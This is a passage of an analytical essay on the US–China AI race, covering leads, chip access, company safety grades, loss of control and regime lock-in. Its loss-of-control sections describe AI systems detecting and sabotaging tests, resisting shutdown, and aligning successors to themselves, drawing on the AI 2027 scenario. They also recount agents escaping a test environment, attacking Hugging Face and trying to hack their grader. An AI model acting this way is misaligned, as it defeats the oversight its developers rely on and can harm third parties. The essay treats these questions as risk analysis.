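| Continues at the ordinary pace | 5 | 9.5 |
| Speeds up tenfold, six months after the leader | 5 | 5 |
| Speeds up fivefold, six months after the leader | 5 | 7.5 |
| Speeds up tenfold at the same time as the leader | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If AI research becomes ten times faster once a country reaches a certain level of capability, a follower that is six months behind and gets there on its own will stay six months behind, but those months will represent ten times as much progress. A follower that speeds up at the same time as the leader, perhaps because it has stolen or copied the leader's methods, will stay six months of ordinary progress behind, which it can cover in 18 days at the faster pace.

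The effect is stronger if progress keeps accelerating. With Chan and colleagues' doubling times, a six-month lead at the start makes the leader's software about 2.5 times as good as the follower's. After 17 months it is roughly 50 times as good, even if the follower stays exactly six months behind. On one reading of the model, the leader could then run 50 times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips. These figures don't measure how much economic or military power the leader would gain.

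Generation time also affects the result. A country that is six months ahead is only two generations ahead if each generation takes three months, but thirteen ahead if each takes two weeks. A short lead is therefore most valuable in a fast takeoff, when people have the least time to test each system.

### How far ahead is the United States?

American models are not far ahead of Chinese ones. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the lead at several months or more, but said the estimate was uncertain. The same month, Edwards and Emberson, cited by Chan and colleagues, estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Anyone can download an open model, while a company keeps a closed one on its own computers. Several of the best-known open models are Chinese, so this estimate is a useful guide to the gap between the two countries, though an inexact one because Chinese companies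 increasingly keep their best models private. The AI Futures Project expected China to stay three to six months behind through 2028.

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) put the ratio at ten to one, which he thought gave the United States a lead of one to two years. The gap in production is even larger. An analysis that Anthropic cites projected that Huawei would make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

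One reason the gap between American and Chinese models is only a few months is that many American companies share the country's chips. According to the AI Futures Project, Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI has 5 to 10%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has barely 1%. If China put most of its chips into one national project, it would have about 10% of the world's total. The leading American company might have 15 to 20%, at most twice as much.

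Alexander's rule gives some idea of how much time such a ratio is worth. Companies have increased their computing power exponentially, so the time advantage should grow with the logarithm of the ratio. If a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, a twofold advantage is worth about 4 to 7 months. That is close to the gap the AI Futures Project predicted.

Export policy can change the ratio quickly. In 2022, the United States began to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. With smuggling at its usual level, it would add 10 times as much, and if American companies could also sell advanced chips to China directly, about twice as much. The American government has since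 loosened its controls several times. Rendall and colleagues note that it now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. How much this narrows the gap will depend on how many chips China gets and how good they are.

Whether the lead lasts also depends on when takeoff begins. The AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to fall in 2027 and 2028, when China would still be struggling to make advanced chips. It thought that with mediocre enforcement of export controls, the American lead might shrink almost to nothing by 2030, and China might make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s. Strict enforcement could delay Chinese independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s. China also has more energy to spare, which would help it more in a later takeoff. Slow progress would therefore make it less likely that the United States is first, even though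 it is ahead now.

### How a follower catches up

Chinese companies learn a good deal directly from American models. Anthropic says they distil these models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and collecting the models' answers. They also use American models as research assistants. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on.

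Distillation works only on models that a follower can use. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use new systems internally. During a fast takeoff, a company might keep its best system to itself for months while using it to help build the next one. Rivals could then copy only the older public version, and the real gap would be larger than the gap between released models.

Stealing a model's weights would avoid that delay and could erase a software lead in a day, but the thief would still need computing power to run the model. A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could run only a fifth as many copies and would probably start to fall behind again. To keep up, it would have to repeat the theft each time the leader produced a much better system.

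Ideas are harder to protect than weights, because researchers can carry them in their heads. Companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers, and can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it. According to the AI Futures Project, this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Governments could impose more secrecy, but that might drive researchers away. Many would quit if their company moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

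China's large population helps it less than one might expect. China produces twice as many doctoral graduates in science and engineering as the United States, but American companies also recruit from the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project argues that even a fourfold advantage in talent would matter little, because in its model a thousandfold increase in talent makes progress only 25 times faster.

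A follower can also obtain the leader's chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic notes a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed it. This is probably the easiest of these routes to block, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories.

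### Is China trying to be first?

According to Anthropic, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the Chinese government wants to lead. But some of the spending began under industrial plans that predate the American export controls, and a government might want its own chips so that it depends less on foreigners, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

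China's plans emphasize using AI more than inventing the most powerful version. Its AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state, and China is also interested in "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Alexander calls the strategy "fast follow", a term he borrows from other observers. As he describes it, China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and meanwhile accept models one to two years behind the American ones. It would try to win by putting its models into factories, drones and robots sooner. He argues that a government that expected recursive self-improvement would never accept such a delay, because the United States might reach superintelligence in that time. His account comes mostly from personal conversations, though he says two other analysts have reached similar conclusions.

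Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if they mean to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has sold advanced chips to China.

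Individual companies may be more ambitious than the government. Alexander makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who he thinks takes superintelligence seriously. Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private, which could mean they are becoming more competitive, but could equally mean they want to earn money from the models.

The public evidence better fits a China that wants to stay close to the frontier and get the most out of AI than one sprinting to reach superintelligence first. It cannot rule out a secret programme or a change of plan. A change would probably require China to gather its scattered chips into a single project, as the AI Futures Project imagined it would start to do in 2026. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance were still training separate flagship models, partly on rented computers abroad.

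## If the AI escapes control, does it matter who built it?

Being ahead is of little use to a country that cannot control the AI it builds. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have studied the dangers of superintelligence for decades, expect sufficiently intelligent AIs to develop goals that bring them into conflict with people, and people to lose, according to the publisher's description on Schweitzer Online. Soares thinks only a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research can prevent extinction, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which interviewed him. Rendall and colleagues are less certain of disaster, but they write that if AI escapes control, "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses".

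### Why an escaped AI would serve no country

The argument starts from misalignment. An AI can behave well in training and still have the wrong goal, like the agent that learned to go to a place instead of collecting a coin. Tests may not reveal this, because leading systems can often detect tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour in response.

More power and resources make almost any goal easier to reach, and being switched off makes it much harder. An AI with the wrong goals therefore has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from shutting it down. A superintelligence would be very good at both. It could copy itself across the internet or talk people into leaving it running. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a superintelligence to gorillas trying to control humans.

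An AI that escaped control could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who pointed out that an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without malice towards ants. An AI that took the planet's land and energy for its own projects would have no reason to spare the country where its data centres stood. Neither government would control the AI, so their plans for it would make no difference, and the value of the outcome would be the same whether country A or country B built it (V_A = V_B). The countries could still differ in how likely each is to lose control.

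An escaped AI might exploit national rivalry. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its own code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race would be the most tempted to accept.

Any of these steps could be wrong. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The first matters most for comparing countries, because a careful builder improves the odds only if alignment is hard but solvable. If nobody can align a superintelligence, careful and careless countries both lose control, and if alignment is easy, both keep it.

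### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes one world in which everyone loses control of AI and another in which only China does. An American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of a Chinese one called DeepCent. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain finds inconclusive signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against the company. For example, Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when an older system adds random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. A whistleblower leaks a memo about the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a new committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

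In the "race" ending, the committee lets Agent-4 carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. During 2028, Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned but has somewhat different goals, tells Beijing the same about America. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a system the AIs designed together. Both governments believe Consensus-1 will serve their people, but it serves the two AIs. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The scenario says little about the Chinese AI's goals because, according to a footnote, "it didn't seem important".

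*AI 2027*'s account of Agent-4 fits the argument that it doesn't matter who built an AI that escapes control. In that scenario, Agent-4's goals grow out of the tasks it practised in training, such as writing code that works and using computing power efficiently. American and Chinese companies train their systems on similar tasks. The two AIs might have different goals, but there is no reason to expect either to share its country's goals.

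In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Outside experts help OpenBrain discover that Agent-4 has been hiding research results so that it can align the next system to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that people can check. Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The president then has five other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their chips. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times what DeepCent has. OpenBrain uses the chips to build aligned successors and slowly pulls ahead again.

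DeepCent suspects that its AI is misaligned, but the company cannot slow down without falling further behind. It chooses an alignment method that takes little time, and the method fails. American diplomats warn China and offer a set of tests. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it has sabotaged the tests. The AI then secretly offers to betray China to Safer-4, the American AI, in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, the AIs organize a bloodless coup in China, followed by elections, and countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls.

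Nationality matters a great deal in this ending, because one country's AI is aligned and the other's is not. But OpenBrain succeeds mainly because it has so many more chips that it can stop, start again with a weaker system and still catch up. DeepCent, with a fifth of the computing power, could not have done that. The scenario also assumes that DeepCent has less expertise in alignment. The American advantage in chips is well documented, but the gap in expertise is much harder to measure. If China had the chips and the experts, the same scenario could end with China's AI aligned and America's misaligned.

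The AI Futures Project first wrote the race ending, which it found most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way people could have stayed in control from the same starting point. It recommends neither ending. In July 2026 it proposed a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It also changed its mind about how far ahead one American company would be. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only one month behind. If OpenBrain paused, it would lose its lead to them before DeepCent caught up.

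### Partial, late and one-sided failures

The argument that it doesn't matter who built the AI applies to an AI that takes over completely. A lesser failure could hurt some countries much more than others. Suppose a group of AI agents escaped and attacked banks and power grids for a week before people stopped them. The government of the country with the data centres could order the power off, question the engineers and read the logs. Other governments could only ask for help, so it would matter to them whether the builder's country noticed quickly and told them the truth.

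The United States and China have begun to prepare for an AI escaping control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A warning would help less if the AI agents had already spread abroad. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That damage would be unlikely to stay within the country that built the agents.

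If control failed late, the builder's country would matter mainly until then. A government might use an obedient AI for ten years, well or badly, before a newer version escaped. Which government it was would matter a great deal to the people living through those years, but would make no difference afterward if the escape killed everyone or took away their descendants' future. Early success could also make a late failure more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments and companies that had aligned one AGI might become complacent, much as countries assume that nuclear deterrence will always work because it has worked so far.

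In the slowdown ending, China suffers first because its AI betrays it, and the United States gains. That is possible only because the United States already has a stronger AI that obeys it. Without one, an AI that escaped in China would threaten the United States about as much as China. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control, so every state has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. They point to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization.

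A country that built superintelligence safely would still have to worry about the next country to try. Even if America builds safe and powerful AI first, China or anyone else could still develop the same capability, according to a commenter's summary of *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The safe builder would have to prevent that, help the newcomer or defend against whatever escaped. Amodei thinks that well-made AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a careful country that comes first could protect everyone, but if attack is easier than defence, its care would protect people only until another builder lost control of its AI.

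### How OpenAI lost control of its agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents escaped OpenAI's control. The attack involved far more agents than people first thought. About 700 took part directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board while looking for ways to pass a common test of hacking ability.

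OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days to find out what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One of them later wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was "a major warning shot". Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

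The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and the agents were trying to score well on a test, not gain power over people. Still, one of the world's leading AI companies could not keep its agents inside a test. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

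The incident is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies would do better or worse. The public knows so much about it because OpenAI published its findings and gave outsiders access. A Chinese company that had the same accident might keep it secret. Chinese companies might also avoid such accidents for now only because their agents are less capable.

METR gave a similar reason for thinking Anthropic's models fairly safe. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability makes catastrophe unlikely whether or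 not a developer is careful. That protection will disappear as models improve, and differences in safety between developers would then begin to matter.

### How do American and Chinese companies compare?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) directly compares nine companies. The institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The table shows their overall grades and their grades in the three categories most relevant to losing control. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for keeping highly advanced AI under control.

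| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | D | F |
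| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, the five American companies average 1.78, roughly a C minus, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, roughly a D minus. But the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and xAI (0.65), both American, is almost twice the gap between the national averages. Two Chinese companies also rank above xAI, where the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

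The rankings can change quickly. In the previous edition, xAI came fourth, ahead of every Chinese company (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later it was seventh. Grades also fell for OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, while Meta's rose.

The clearest difference between the two countries is that all five American companies have published safety frameworks and none of the three Chinese companies has. These documents explain which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Whether they make a loss of control less likely is a matter of judgement, and the reviewers doubted that they do much. They found that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

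The four highest-ranked companies, all American, have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

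The grades probably exaggerate the national difference somewhat, because they partly reward openness. One of the six categories is information sharing, and companies can fill gaps in the public evidence by answering a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, though neither did xAI. A company that did good safety work in private would score badly. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in work they never see, so secrecy is itself some reason for concern.

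China has some AI safety research, but there is little evidence of how much or how good it is. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, and Alibaba with telling the public more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, attended the Paris launch of a Chinese network of AI safety organizations in February 2025. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he describes the network's work on testing models as advanced. He also reports that some Chinese models lacked safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That is evidence of carelessness about misuse, but not necessarily about control.

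### Laws and the power to stop

American companies already lead in openness, and some American states now require it. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These duties make problems easier to see, but a company can publish, report and pass an audit while continuing to build a more dangerous system.

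Chinese law focuses more on what AI tells the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. The service must also uphold "core socialist values". The measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. This exemption leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, since a company would probably use its most advanced AI internally first. The Future of Life Institute says the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect this regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety. Its reviewers said that relying on government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI was "complete passivity".

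Either government could probably stop a company if it wanted to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, and it later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. Washington can therefore act quickly, at least against a product already on sale. Stopping a secret system that was helping to build its own successor would be harder, because officials would first have to know about it.

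The Chinese government may be better placed to find out. *China won't win the AI race*, another LessWrong post, argues that the Communist Party already watches AI development closely and seems to plan to put officials inside the relevant companies, if it has not done so yet. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the American government steps in only after a whistleblower goes to the newspapers.

### Who would be more likely to stop?

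The same post draws on an interview with Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, to argue that a ruling party obsessed with keeping power should fear a rogue superintelligence more than a democracy does. Amodei has compared advanced AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre, which such a party might see as an invasion. Someone who thinks the party cares mainly about power might therefore be more inclined to trust it to stop an AI that threatened its rule.

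As evidence that China is willing to slow down, the post notes that Beijing has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips and has publicized court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Neither has much to do with losing control of an AI. A government might refuse foreign chips to help its own chipmakers, and protect jobs to avoid unrest. The examples show that China sometimes puts other goals ahead of rapid AI progress, but they do not show that it would halt a promising project because its engineers were worried.

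The post also raises the best objection to its own argument, that bad news may not reach the people who could act on it. Citing the Chernobyl accident, it suggests that an official who found a problem might ignore it or patch it over to avoid being seen as a troublemaker. China has punished people for revealing real problems in public, so an engineer there would have to warn the party privately and hope that it listened. The United States has a freer press and stronger courts, but these help only if someone outside the company learns of the danger in time. Nobody has yet seen either government face such a choice, so these are guesses based on how each has behaved in other crises.

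*Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a discussion among people who work on or follow AI safety, includes several other arguments that a Chinese lead would be less safe. One is that American companies are more likely to spend time and money on alignment. Another is that the world is more likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in the United States. Some participants add that American safety advocates have more influence over American companies. The safety ratings give the first two claims some support. The claim about influence is mostly an impression, and the four companies' retreat from their promises to pause counts against it.

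The person who started the discussion doubted the whole idea, saying that governments may at some point have to shut down profitable and popular AI projects and that the United States was not a good bet to do it. Another participant had heard the same people give different reasons at different times for fearing a Chinese lead. Sometimes they said it made an AI takeover more likely, and sometimes that China would use a controlled AI badly. That suggests some people choose the reason to suit the audience. One participant attributed about two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of takeover and three-fifths to a worse future if people kept control. The same participant added that the higher takeover risk might have nothing to do with China itself, because China is most likely to win if the two countries are close, and a close race leaves everyone less time to be careful.

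Amodei writes that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. A company in either country could do these things well or badly. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Someone could agree because of what such a state might do with an obedient AI, without believing that the state was more likely to lose control of one.

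Like Aschenbrenner, several people in the discussion prefer an American lead because the United States could spend part of it on safety. The same argument would favour China if China had the longer lead. For now it favours the United States, provided that American companies would slow down. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but none promised to stop first. Their support was conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could check.

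One participant pointed out that policymakers can rarely choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. More often, they can affect only whether China gets it 3 to 6 months or 6 to 12 months after the United States.

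## If one state controls an all-powerful AI, how different would the outcome be?

Suppose a country keeps control of its superintelligence and gains a decisive strategic advantage from it, even over nuclear-armed rivals. How much it matters whether that country is the United States or China would then depend only on how well or badly each would use that power (V_A and V_B in the formula).

People disagree enormously about how much the outcome would depend on which state it was. Some expect a Chinese victory to bring permanent tyranny. Others think almost any ruler with unlimited wealth and perfect advice would let people live well, so it would hardly matter which country won.

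### Ruling without consent

Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Its main example is Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghur minority in western China, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Anthropic thinks this already allows more repression than people alone could manage, and that better AI would make repression cheaper and more thorough. Chinese exports of the technology have also helped autocrats in other countries suppress dissent.

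Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officers who have lost faith in a ruler may join a coup or stand aside. Perfectly obedient AI soldiers would do none of these things. A government whose AI also did most of the country's work would have little to fear from strikes and would not need its citizens' taxes.

An American government with an AI army could ignore its people as easily as China's could. It would start out with elections, independent courts and a free press, but these work partly because officials and soldiers respect them, and an AI would obey whoever commanded it.

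### How a regime could become permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible for a regime to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They begin with the reasons past regimes fell or changed, and ask whether each would still apply.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
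| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death of leaders | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | Medicine might stop ageing, and AI systems do not age |
| New technology that favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | An overwhelmingly strong regime could survive the change or ban the technology |
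| Coups and revolts | Soldiers join a rebellion or fail to stop it | AI systems would do the soldiers' work |

The evidence about ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Ending ageing would therefore do little to prolong a regime that was still vulnerable to coups.

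Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the future is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. Human extinction would be one example. They worry most about value lock-in, after which powerful people and AI systems are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside a narrow range.

A regime that wanted to lock in its values would first have to preserve them. Written rules do this badly because the people who write them cannot foresee every question. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented long after they died. An AI system could learn the views of the regime's founders through years of conversation with them, and later rulers could start a fresh copy of it whenever they needed a judgment.

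Keeping the copies accurate is fairly easy. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point in the data, the chance that most of them are wrong there is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. The regime could keep copies on several continents, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

The AI systems that run the regime must also stay loyal, which is harder to guarantee. They have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to a version that has passed thorough tests. Other systems that had learned less, and so had less chance to drift, could supervise them. If some argument reliably changed the systems' loyalties, the regime could keep all of them from encountering it. In the extreme case, the regime could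 halt philosophy, or even technological progress.

Finally, the regime has to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. It could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power that roughly matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 per person per year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so one more decade at those rates would cut the yearly cost to between $300 and $15,000 per person, and AI would probably have made the world much richer too. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to go so far. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for other star systems.

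The argument requires AI to be aligned, but only in a fairly undemanding way. Human-level AI would be enough, and a regime without competitors could use slow, expensive methods to check its systems. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a regime that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts stagnation. They acknowledge they can't rule out every way an AI system's values might drift, and they claim only that permanent rule is possible, not that anyone will want it.

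Many rulers would probably want some degree of lasting stability. AI could bring so much technological and political change within a few years that leaders would need unusually stable institutions just to stay safe and in power for the rest of their lives. Once they had built those institutions, making them last for centuries might take little extra effort. They would not have to decide at the start exactly which values to preserve.

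Lock-in could make a moderate difference between two governments matter far more, because later generations could not correct it. But it need not mean tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, or build institutions that resist all change except through voting or moral reflection. The outcomes would differ most if one country locked in its citizens' power to change their minds and the other locked in a party's doctrine.

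Even so, stopping one country from locking in its values would not permanently prevent others from doing so. If the chance of somebody locking in their values were only 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. The alternative to a Chinese or American lock-in may therefore be a later one by someone else, perhaps after more thought and with more people taking part.

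### Would abundance make the ruler harmless?

A government whose power was permanent might have less reason to hurt people. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that China put Uyghurs in camps because it was afraid they would revolt. Nobody could revolt against a government that controlled a superintelligence, so he sees no reason for it to put people in camps. There would also be so much wealth that sharing it would cost the ruler almost nothing. Anyone who wanted a private utopia could ask the AI to build one in an unclaimed star system.

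On this view, a ruler needs only enough decency to avoid ruining the future and to take the AI's advice. Alexander thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet this standard. He admits that much depends on the ruler not being a sadist.

Fear of revolt explains only some repression. China's one-child policy, which lasted from 1980 to 2015, was mainly an attempt to slow population growth. Democracies have also forced people to conform for moral reasons. In the 19th century the American government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it. A government that thinks a way of life is wrong, backward or wasteful can suppress it even if it doesn't feel threatened, and AI would make that easier.

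The fear might also last long enough to do permanent damage. After building a superintelligence, a government would still need years to replace its soldiers, disarm its rivals and make sure its officials were loyal. Until then it would be vulnerable and have strong reason to crack down. Killings could not be undone later, and a minority whose language and religion had disappeared might not recover them.

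Alexander's argument gives some reason to expect milder rule in the long run. A secure government could let people say what they liked and use small drones to stop only those who turned violent. Entrenched dictatorships have seldom relaxed like this, but none has been completely safe from overthrow. People in such a state could complain freely but couldn't change anything, which would be much better than a prison camp but far less than most people mean by freedom.

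Some surveillance might be necessary under any government. If advanced technology let small groups build weapons that could kill millions, an American world government would have to watch for such groups too. Governments would differ in how much else they watched for and in whether anyone could stop them from misusing what they learned.

### What abundance cannot settle

The case for expecting generous rulers is that people benefit less and less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves. Imagine a ruler who wants the first trillion dollars for personal use and would rather give away the rest. With half a trillion dollars, this ruler gives away nothing. With two trillion, the ruler gives away half, and with a thousand trillion, 99.9%. In a very rich civilization, even a ruler with only a weak wish to do good would then put almost all the wealth toward it.

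Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* series that William MacAskill co-wrote, accepts some of this reasoning but finds two gaps in it. First, some selfish wishes could absorb any fortune, such as a ruler's wish for ever more shrines to himself or for more galaxies than a rival has. Second, a ruler might give the whole surplus to an ideology that does nobody any good.

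Today's billionaires are a discouraging precedent. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, although they could not spend the rest on ordinary comforts. This is weak evidence about a ruler with a million times as much, but it shows that people can become very rich and still have other uses for their money.

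Status stays scarce however rich everyone becomes. Alexander expects disputes over who gets the star systems closest to Earth, when people may have children, and what kinds of simulation they may agree to enter, but he would let either country's institutions settle them. That is reasonable for allocating stars but less so for regulating reproduction, because a government that set those rules would decide who existed, and China and the United States have regulated reproduction very differently.

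According to a commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, growth can settle most conflicts between people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes can conflict however much wealth there is. For example, a devout government that controlled a thousand galaxies might still object to atheists living in a neighboring one.

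Abundance also does little for beings that cannot protest. Forethought observes that oppressed groups of people won better treatment partly by striking, protesting and persuading others. Chickens cannot do this, and people kill roughly 200 million of them a day. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, so a ruler could pass Alexander's test and still let the practice continue. Wealth has not helped so far. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. In future, people might design digital minds that never complain about their work. These minds might be able to suffer, and they could far outnumber people.

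This is a serious objection to the claim that any ruler who isn't a sadist would be good enough, but it gives little reason to prefer one country over the other. Both China and the United States have factory farms, and both have billionaires. If both would probably neglect animals and digital minds, both outcomes are worse than Alexander expects, but the gap between them may still be small.

### Would every ruler reach the same values?

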